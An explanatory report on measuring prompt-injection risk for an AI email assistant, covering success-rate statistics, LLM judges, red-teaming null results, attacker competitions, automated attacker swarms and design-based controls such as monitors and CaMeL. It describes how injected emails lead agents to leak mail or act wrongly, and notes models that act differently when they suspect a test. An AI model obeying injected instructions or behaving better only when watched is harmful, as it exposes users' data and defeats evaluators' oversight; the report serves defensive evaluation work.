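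Testers should therefore publish the rate for each email as well as the average. If one email causes a leak in 40 of its 100 runs, the worst case is probably around 40 per cent or higher, since an untried email may be worse. Attackers who adapt their emails to the assistant look for the ones that succeed most often, so their success rates can be far above the average for a fixed list.

### Demonstrating very low rates

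Suppose the buyer wants a limit of one in a million. The 3/*n* approximation gives about three million attempts without a success.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

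Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one experimental program and calculated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because testing finds the easily triggered bugs first and the rest rarely cause a failure.

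Their formulas give more favorable results for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls to 16 days. The email assistant has some of this advantage. If a test run takes ten seconds, three million runs would take most of a year on one copy but little more than eight hours on 1,000 copies, which the buyer could probably afford.

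What the three million runs would establish is another matter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should conclude after watching it run for a time *t*₀ without failure. On their way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

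*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system thus has an even chance of lasting as long again. Counting attempts instead of hours, 3,000 harmless attempts on the email assistant would give a probability of 3,000/13,000, or 23 per cent, that the next 10,000 are harmless too. For an even chance that the next million are harmless, the testers would need to have already seen a million harmless attempts. The observer can be more confident only if they start with good reasons to trust the system, and Littlewood and Strigini found that past success with a development method rarely provides strong enough reasons.

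This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can calculate a system's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Aircraft engineers can record what a flight computer receives on real flights and test with similar inputs. Nobody can record the emails that an attacker will write next year, so even three million attempts without a successful attack are much weaker evidence about emails unlike those in the test than about similar ones.

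Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible. As the number of runs became less of an obstacle, other doubts became more important, including whether testers could trust the "oracle", the part of the test that decides whether each result is correct. In a test for prompt injection, the oracle is the success check.

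### How testers judge success

Testers can most reliably tell whether an attack succeeded by checking what happened outside the model. For example, they can put an invented account number in one of the user's private emails and write attacks that try to get it sent to an address the testers control. If the number arrives, the attack has succeeded, whatever the assistant's summary to the user contains. A simple program can check this across thousands of runs and will almost never raise a false alarm.

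Such a program can still miss leaks. The assistant might write the number out in words, send a different private email, or save the number in a draft that the user sends the next day. Testers can search for more markers and inspect the drafts folder, but they can only check for leaks they have thought of.

Unwanted effects should not all count equally. In tairc's scheme, repeating an attacker's text is a failure, proposing an unauthorised action is a worse one, and a completed action is worse than one that another control stopped. For example, the email assistant might try to send private mail in 5 per cent of attack attempts while the approval box stops every message. A report should give both the 5 per cent and the zero messages sent, because together they show that the approval box works and how much depends on it.

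Some injections leave nothing for a program to find. If an email slants the summary in its sender's favour, someone has to read the summary. Testers often give this job to a second language model, which acts as a judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

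TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

They describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. A judge classifies about 80 per cent of each system's outputs correctly, yet the measured rates are 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so equal overall accuracy does not make the comparison fair.

When attacks rarely succeed, false alarms outnumber real successes among the runs the judge flags. Suppose the email assistant's true rate is 0.1 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of failures. The measured rate will be about 1.1 per cent, roughly eleven times the true rate. In 3,000 attempts the judge would flag about 33 runs, of which about three are real leaks. The false alarms are easy to remove, because a person can read 33 runs in an afternoon.

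Missed successes are harder to find, because they are among the thousands of runs that the judge did not flag. If the judge misses a random fifth of successes, the upper bound on the success rate after 3,000 attempts with nothing flagged rises only from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. But if it always misses one type of leak, such as a slightly slanted summary, the result contains no information about that type. An injection could also mislead the judge, just as it could mislead a second model that reviews the assistant's actions.

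Judges make mistakes that depend on the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a judge built on GPT-4 often marked as harmful. The judges rarely made that mistake with other models. Evaluators can address this by having people label a sample of runs from each system and publishing the judge's error rates for each system.

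An attack success rate can be misleading even if every response is judged correctly, because some test cases may ask for nothing harmful. One set of jailbreaking requests included ten on political activities, which were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, two were clearly acceptable and seven were borderline. The reported success rate of more than 80 per cent in this category therefore showed little about safety. Similarly, a test email that asks the assistant to confirm receipt could inflate the measured success rate of prompt injection if the buyer does not mind such confirmations.

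### Models that recognise a test

Even with a large sample and an accurate success check, the measured rate is biased if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world. The finding covers Anthropic's evaluations in general and does not show that the models resist injections better when they suspect a test.

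If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the measured attack success rate could be far too low. Suppose the model behind the email assistant recognises 80 per cent of test emails as tests and never leaks in those runs, but leaks in 1 per cent of the others. The testers will measure a rate of about 0.2 per cent, while a real attacker, whose emails do not look like tests, will succeed 1 per cent of the time. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

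The bias could also go the other way, since a model that identifies the inbox as fake might be less careful with its contents. Testers can't rule out either bias by counting how often the model writes that it may be in a test, because it may react to signs of a test without mentioning them. It is better to run the same attacks in two inboxes, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as the testers can make it. If the success rates differ, the realistic inbox probably gives the better estimate, though it may still contain clues that the testers have overlooked.

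### AMTSO's guidelines for testing protective products

Many companies sell guards and monitors for agents, and antivirus testers have begun to work out how to compare them. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) is a June draft by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and test laboratories. AMTSO adopted and published its guidance on 2 September, according to its *Documents* page.

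The draft bars testers from using real customer records, live accounts or infrastructure outside their control. These precautions are sensible, but invented people and test servers could help a model recognise a test. The draft also calls for realistic data, tools and workflows, which partly offsets this problem.

Its most useful rule is that an attack normally counts only if it succeeds when the protective product is off. Suppose testers send 1,000 attack emails to an assistant, and the model ignores 950 by itself. They then switch on a guard, which stops 40 of the 50 that had worked. The guard's seller could advertise that users were safe from 99 per cent of the attacks, but under AMTSO's rule the guard's success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Someone buying the whole assistant still needs to know that 10 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, because it doesn't matter to the user which component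 stopped an attack.

The draft recommends checking the attacks without the guard both before and after the main test. If the provider updates the model during the test, some attacks may stop working for reasons unrelated to the guard. For the same reason, testers have to record separately the cases in which the model itself refused.

An alert also has to come in time. If the guard raises one after the private mail has been sent, the result is "detected but not prevented". If the model flags an email as suspicious but still follows the instructions in it, the product gets no credit. Testers can also mark a run as inconclusive, for example when their logs contradict each other.

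When a model's randomness affects the outcome, the draft has testers repeat the run and report the spread of results instead of a single pass or fail. Testers choose the number of repetitions, and the draft sets no threshold for a good product. They must report false positives separately from attack results, and say whether the product blocked an attack automatically or asked the user to decide. If it asked the user, they should also say whether the request gave a reasonable user enough information to decide well. The email assistant's approval box, for example, offers little protection if it shows only an address and a button.

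### What developers publish in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, gives attack success rates for its own models and for competitors on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these figures:

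| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. If the attempts had been independent, the rates within 15 attempts would have been about 3.0 and 7.2 per cent, so here too the attempts were not independent.

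TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores.

The rates in this table are much more comparable than most published rates, because the models faced the same benchmark with the same number of tries. The gap between 2 and 20 per cent is too large to be sampling error. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 might be sampling error, since there are only 28 scenarios and attacks within the same scenario probably have related outcomes. Anthropic helped to build the benchmark, so it had a better opportunity than its competitors to prepare for attacks of this kind, whether or not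 it did.

Comparing figures from different tests is much riskier, even for one model. On the benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's card. A competing model could look better or worse than Opus 4.8 depending on which of the three figures it was compared with.

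When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a hopeful conclusion from this. But if the scenarios were a random sample of those that users will meet, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3 per cent, so the result is compatible with a successful attack in one scenario out of 50. The result is very good, but the test is too small to show that the problem is solved.

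The OpenAI figures in the table come from Anthropic's card. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's own card for the older GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates rose under sustained attack. The company Promptfoo independently tested that model and found that the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3 per cent at the start to 78.5 per cent over multi-turn conversations. That result is not comparable with the 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model, the type of attack and the number of tries all differ.

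Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation it covers. A buyer who reads only those results would miss the card's warnings that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

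None of these rates was measured on the email assistant, which has its own system prompt, tools and guard. Its supplier can reasonably use the table to choose a model, but somebody still has to attack the assistant itself to find out whether it meets the limit of one leak in 1,000 attempts.

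## What red teaming shows when it finds nothing

Suppose the supplier of the email assistant hires a team to attack it, and after two weeks the team reports that it could not make the assistant leak any mail. This is red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and search for attacks that work. A single leak would have proved that the assistant is vulnerable. Finding none may mean that the assistant is hard to attack, or that the team lacked skill, ran out of time or had to obey restrictions that a criminal would ignore.

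### A search, not a measurement

In a benchmark run, testers send a static attack set to a system and count the successes. Anyone with the same set can repeat the run, which makes it good for comparing models. Red teamers choose each attempt based on the result of the last one, so the share of their attempts that succeed means much less. They might send 500 emails based on an idea that never works and then break the assistant with the next email. The important results are whether they found an attack and how much effort it took.

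A conventional penetration test also searches for flaws, but mostly for known kinds, such as an unpatched server or an account with too many permissions. Once the testers find one, engineers can usually look for the same mistake elsewhere and fix it. When a red team finds a harmful email, the supplier learns of one input that makes the model fail, but nobody can list the other inputs that would cause a failure for the same reason.

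In practice the two overlap. Microsoft's red team has examined more than 100 generative AI products. Its *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as going beyond benchmarks of the model alone by imitating real attacks on whole systems. For the email assistant, that means attacking it with the guard and the approval box switched on, because a real attacker would have to get past them too.

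How far a failed search should reassure the buyer depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *v* be the probability, before the test, that an attacker within the threat model could find an email that works. Let *d* be the probability that the red team finds one if that is so. When the team finds nothing, the probability that the assistant is vulnerable falls from *v* to

*v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)]

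Suppose the buyer is initially 90 per cent sure that the system has a weakness. If a team that would find an existing weakness four times out of five finds nothing, that probability falls to 64 per cent. If the team would find it one time in ten, the probability falls only to 89 per cent, so its report is almost useless. Skill, access, time and freedom to adapt matter because they determine *d*, the probability that the team finds an existing weakness.

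### What static attack sets missed

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that new attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, using a random selection of the tasks in a simulated office. On the tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

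The team had not used these tasks to develop its attacks, so it cannot simply have tailored the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulations of banking, travel booking and workplace chat, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about the product.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases. The original attacks succeeded in 56 per cent of cases against an undefended agent built on Vicuna-7B, and the best defence cut this to 12 per cent. Adaptive attacks then succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence. One detector flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks but only 1 per cent of the adaptive ones.

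The defences may still have had some effect. Only 9 per cent of the original attacks succeeded against an undefended agent built on Llama 3, so much of the rise to over 50 per cent must have come from attacks that were better at misleading the model itself. Both models are also small and old, and the attackers could inspect the inner workings of the model and the defence, which a stranger attacking a commercial email assistant could not do.

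Larger models and a wider range of defences gave similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special prompts, extra training, detectors and hidden checks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, rose from 2 per cent with a static attack set to 96 per cent with adaptive attacks. The most resistant detector missed 71 per cent of attacks.

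Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method seemed most likely to beat each defence and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not what resources an attacker would need. The email assistant's buyer, who worries about a stranger with a few thousand attempts, needs to know both.

"Adaptive" can also mean two things. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from attackers who revise their attempts after each response. Nasr and colleagues found that an attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it took no account of how MELON works, and 95 per cent when it used full knowledge of it. A red team that works without the design documents may therefore miss weaknesses, though in this case it would have found most of them.

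### Public competitions

Competitions attract far more attackers than a supplier could hire. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios and more than 62,000 successes. Every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers had asked participants to elicit.

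Yet only about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a tester who made 20 of them would have had about a 50 per cent chance of seeing no success, and might have reported that the agent was secure. The 3.4 per cent is not a rate for indirect injection, because the competition also included users who attacked the agent directly and requests for prohibited text. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks.

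*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed some 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in a later competition on indirect injection. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded against every model, but only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, and none worked against it in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

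The 24 unbroken scenarios are a null result, and how much they show depends on how many attacks each one faced and who made them. The model faced an average of about 320 attempts per scenario, but people chose their own targets, so some scenarios probably received far fewer. A few skilled participants accounted for much of the success, so it also matters whether any of them tried a given scenario. Nobody extracted the secret in Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge either, but participants averaged only three attempts each, which left them little room to learn from failure.

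Attackers with more skill or time than the participants could exceed the success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report. The paper calls these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and a real attacker usually could not. This extra information makes participants more successful than an ordinary attacker, but it does not establish an upper bound. For each model, total successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so there is no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Some of the later successes may have been slight variations on earlier ones, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

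The researchers also tried successful attacks from the competition on other models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks selected from those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If the email assistant runs on a strong model, its supplier learns almost nothing by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones.

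Gray Swan, which runs the competition, has held further rounds, the latest in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in their production software. Such a bounty is closer to what the buyer of an email assistant needs than a test of models in simulated scenarios is.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

By late 2026 the human attacks from these competitions had largely stopped working on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of them worked on each of several recent Gemini and Claude models. To find out whether this meant the models were secure, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an automated attacker from 16 agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

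They ran it on 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each, and varied the model that powered the attacking agents. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
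| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

The first row is the clearest example of a misleading null result. Three weaker attackers each made 15,000 attempts on Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded. A stronger attacker broke 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts and 34 with about twice as many. In a separate comparison, one of the three weaker attackers broke about 1 per cent of scenarios.

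Access to the target's reasoning also made a difference. With it, one of the weaker attackers, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash, broke eight of the scenarios.

These percentages do not predict how often a product would leak mail. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record a blood pressure reading when the user had only asked it to book a tutor. A model might record the reading and still refuse to send private mail to a stranger. Comparing the attackers with each other is more informative, because they all faced the same conditions.

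OpenAI has also automated the search. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a model to attack other models. On scenarios from the late-2025 competition, it found more working attacks than the human red teamers had. In a separate experiment with a different attacker, refining one attack in response to the target's behaviour worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap tended to grow with the number of attempts. A red team that has to write all its emails in advance therefore loses much of the benefit of making many attempts.

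Only a year earlier, people had outperformed automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A report of a null result therefore needs to include the date of the search, because a search that was among the best available in 2025 may be weak now.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

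The weaker attackers also failed 15,000 times against Gemini 4 Argon, so the number alone is not enough reason to trust the filter. The better reason is that a reviewer can read the filter's code and confirm that every response passes through it. The reviewer would still have to check whether the filter recognises a secret that the model has reworded or encoded.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

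Evaluators of conventional security products, such as smart cards and firewalls, have an established way to state how hard an attack is. The methodology that accompanies the Common Criteria, an international standard for these evaluations, scores the "attack potential" an attack requires. Version 3.1 adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
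| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Closely guarded secrets: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Access is difficult to get: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

An attack that scores below 10 requires only "basic" attack potential. The next levels are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24). The evaluators search for attacks that an attacker at an agreed level could carry out, and the product fails if they find one. If they find only harder attacks, they record these as residual vulnerabilities and the product can still pass. The evaluators can then claim that the product resists an attacker with, say, moderate attack potential, but not that it is secure.

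Scoring attacks this way would be more informative than reporting "no leaks found" for the email assistant. Suppose that an expert (6 points) finds an email that causes a leak after three weeks (4 points), using public information, a personal subscription and an ordinary computer (0 points each). The attack scores 10. If nobody can find a lower-scoring attack, the assistant resists attackers with basic potential but not those with enhanced-basic potential.

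Suppose someone packages the expert's method as a program. A competent user (3 points) runs it and has a working email the same day, so the attack scores 3. If somebody then posts the email online, a layman can copy it in a minute, and the score drops to 0. The assistant has not changed, but it no longer resists even the weakest attacker in the scheme.

Any attack can become easier once it is public, so evaluators of smart cards score the difficulty of discovering an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it. Repeating an attack on a smart card may still require the card, laboratory equipment and skill, while repeating one on the email assistant only requires sending an email. The difficulty of discovering an attack on the assistant therefore protects users only until the attack spreads or the supplier blocks it.

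Automation makes the scores for time and expertise less useful as well. A search that takes one person a month might take 100 copies of a program only an afternoon, so attempts and money would be better measures than days. Automation also lets attackers rent expertise, as the results for Gemini 4 Argon suggest.

Kurakin and colleagues also measured the effect of reusing successful strategies across scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, their strongest attacker broke 65 per cent of scenarios when it started with no record of past successes and could not build one. It broke 95 per cent when it could save strategies that had worked in one scenario and use them in the next.

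Opportunity carries over best, because the supplier has some control over it. If the assistant's mail server blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages, an attacker has fewer chances to experiment on a real user. But this does little to stop someone who practices on their own subscription, or who develops the attack on another model and relies on it working on this one too.

The five factors are still a good checklist for the assistant, but the points and levels don't mean what they do for a smart card. A more useful statement would describe the effort directly, for example: "In October 2026, two experienced testers who knew the full design spent $20,000 on computing and made 50,000 attempts on a private copy, using the strongest attacking model they could obtain. They found no email that caused a leak." A buyer can compare that with what a likely attacker would spend. The report should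 also estimate how many users an attacker could reach with a single working email before the supplier reacted.

### What a report of no findings should contain

Readers can judge a failed search only if the report describes the searchers. *IH-Challenge* is a good example of such a description, although its attackers did find weaknesses. In that study, 127 paid workers attacked several versions of GPT-5 Mini, with a bounty, usually $510, on each combination of system and task type. Against the original model they averaged 33 attempts per task. They succeeded in 36 per cent of tasks but only 1.5 per cent of attempts, so workers who stopped after a few attempts would usually have found nothing.

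For the email assistant, the report should state the testers' experience, what they knew about the guard, whether they could see the assistant's reasoning, and how many attempts they made. It should also list anything they were not allowed to do. If the supplier banned attachments from the test, the result does not cover them.

The number of attempts can exaggerate how widely the team searched, since many of them may be versions of one idea. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore treats coverage, the number of distinct techniques an attacker can make work, as a separate goal from the attack success rate. When no attack works, the team can instead list the approaches it tried and roughly how much effort it spent on each. Near misses also belong in the report, such as an email that led the assistant to attempt a leak, which only the approval box stopped.

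The team and the supplier should agree on a stopping rule before the test. Otherwise the supplier could end it after a week without findings, or the testers could stop when they lose interest. Kurakin and colleagues stopped testing a scenario after a success or once every agent had used its 20 attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and another 21 within the next 170, so a team that stopped at 150 would have missed most of the vulnerable scenarios found with the full budget. A sensible rule for the assistant would set a minimum number of attempts and add more if the last quarter still produced new near misses.

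The report should also contain evidence that the team could have found a weakness. The supplier could prepare ten copies of the assistant, each with a different planted weakness, and mix them with unaltered copies without telling the testers which are which. One altered copy might have a guard that skips forwarded messages, and another might run on an older model that others have already broken. If the testers found eight of the ten weaknesses, the best estimate of *d* would be 80 per cent, though with so few cases the 95 per cent interval would run from about 44 to 97 per cent.

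Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, since somebody had to think of them. Real weaknesses that another team found and kept secret would make a better check. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, for example, people had broken every scenario in the set, but the automated search missed 31 per cent of them. If the supplier had used that search alone, a null result for one of those scenarios would have had a *d* of only about 0.69, even though the search was strong enough to beat most published defences.

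Some of these details would help attackers. tairc recommends a public report that covers the threat model, versions, scope and results, and a restricted record of the exact attacks for people who have to repair or check the system. It also warns that vendors can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings, so the public report should disclose any serious failure. A null result needs less secrecy than most results because it contains no working attack.

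### Is red teaming theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent exercises and the research literature. They found open questions about what red teaming means, what role it could play in regulation and how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them safer. The two-week test of the email assistant would fit that description if the supplier picked the team, restricted the scope and published only "no leaks found".

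*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in military war games as a way of thinking critically about a whole plan. A team doing that might ask why the email assistant has permission to send mail when most users only want summaries, a question that no number of failed attacks on the model would prompt.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's team concedes that some scepticism about red teaming is healthy. It responds by describing the threat model that guides its work and presenting case studies of attacks on complete products. This answers the complaint that red teaming is too narrow better than the complaint that it gives false reassurance, because a list of what the team found cannot show how much it missed.

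OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) defends the practice more concretely. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent and let it test each attack in a simulator, where it could read the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The attacking model found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders.

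In one case, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led it to send the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The search seems to have been more than security theatre, because it found a serious weakness before any known attacker used it, and OpenAI acted on the result.

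But the exercise was useful because it found attacks that worked. OpenAI does not claim that the updated agent is secure, and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The post also does not give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the agent became.

Training a model against an attacker makes that attacker's later failures harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues used the attacker GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which did well on a broad range of tests, although they describe robustness as "far from solved". If GPT-Red now fails to break GPT-5.6, the model may have become harder to attack in general, or it may have learned to resist only GPT-Red. An outside team whose attacks OpenAI had never used in training could help show which is true.

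## Proving a narrower property through system design

Benchmarks and red teams can provide evidence that a model is hard to fool. A supplier can also try to show that a fooled model cannot cause a particular action, such as sending mail to a stranger. This claim is much narrower than "the model is never fooled", but a supplier can sometimes prove it, because the model only requests a tool call and ordinary software controls whether the call runs.

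Such a proof assumes that the model might request anything, and shows that the software still won't perform the forbidden action. The proof therefore holds however the model responds to an email, and reviewers need to understand only the software, as they do with parameterised queries. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to agents that write code. It treats every tool call as an untrusted request, which the software checks against permissions stored outside the conversation, where text that the model reads cannot change them.

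### What a monitor can enforce exactly

Amer and colleagues also proved a version of their guard theorem for monitors (Theorem 2). Let *Bad* be the set of forbidden sequences of actions. The empty sequence is never in *Bad*, and a forbidden sequence stays forbidden whatever the program does next, since no later action can undo a leak. Before each action, the monitor receives the sequence so far with the next action added, and either allows the action or stops the program. An exact monitor stops a program if and only if the next action would make its sequence forbidden.

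An exact monitor exists if and only if *Bad* is decidable. If an algorithm decides *Bad*, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can check whether a sequence is forbidden by giving the monitor the sequence's actions one at a time. If *Bad* is undecidable, a monitor that stops every violation also blocks infinitely many permitted sequences.

A monitor can exactly enforce any rule that only lists forbidden actions, by checking each action against the list just before the program performs it. No algorithm can always predict from a program's text whether the program will perform a listed action, but the monitor doesn't need to make that prediction.

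One such rule for the email assistant is "No mail goes to an address the user did not supply." Let *U* be the set of addresses the user has typed or picked from a list. Before each message leaves, the monitor checks that every recipient is in *U*. A stranger's email may cause the model to request a message to the stranger, but the monitor will block every such request, whichever tokens the model samples.

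The theorem assumes that the monitor sees every action and can stop it. If the assistant's calendar tool emails invitations to guests, a monitor that covers only the send tool does not enforce the rule. Ordinary software must also compile *U*. If the model compiled it from the conversation, a stranger's email could cause the model to add an address.

Amer and colleagues contrast this with rules about what a message contains. If a rule forbids delivering certain texts, the monitor has to classify each text before delivering it. This is the same problem a guard has to solve, and no exact monitor exists when the set of forbidden texts is undecidable.

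### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the mail

If the user's accountant is in *U*, the address monitor would allow a message to the accountant no matter who requested it. A stranger's email could therefore still make the assistant send the accountant a private medical letter. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by preventing the text of an email from adding steps to the assistant's plan.

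Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise Priya's latest email and send the summary to the accountant. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the CaMeL design, describes CaMeL's use of two language models. One, the privileged model, reads only the user's request and writes its plan as a short program that finds the email, gets a summary and sends it to the accountant. It finishes the program before any software opens the email.

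An interpreter then runs the program. To get the summary, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a result. If the email contains an injected instruction, the quarantined model may obey it and return a false summary, but it cannot add a step that searches the inbox for medical letters.

The interpreter also gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record which data the value came from. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool and its tagged inputs, then either allows the call or denies it with a reason. A policy for the send tool could require that the recipient's address come from the user's request.

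Tags are necessary because a series of permitted steps can add up to a leak. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential quarterly document, summarises it, drafts a message and sends it to someone outside the company. The user is allowed to take each step. If the document's confidential tag carries over to the summary and the draft, the policy can block the message from being sent outside.

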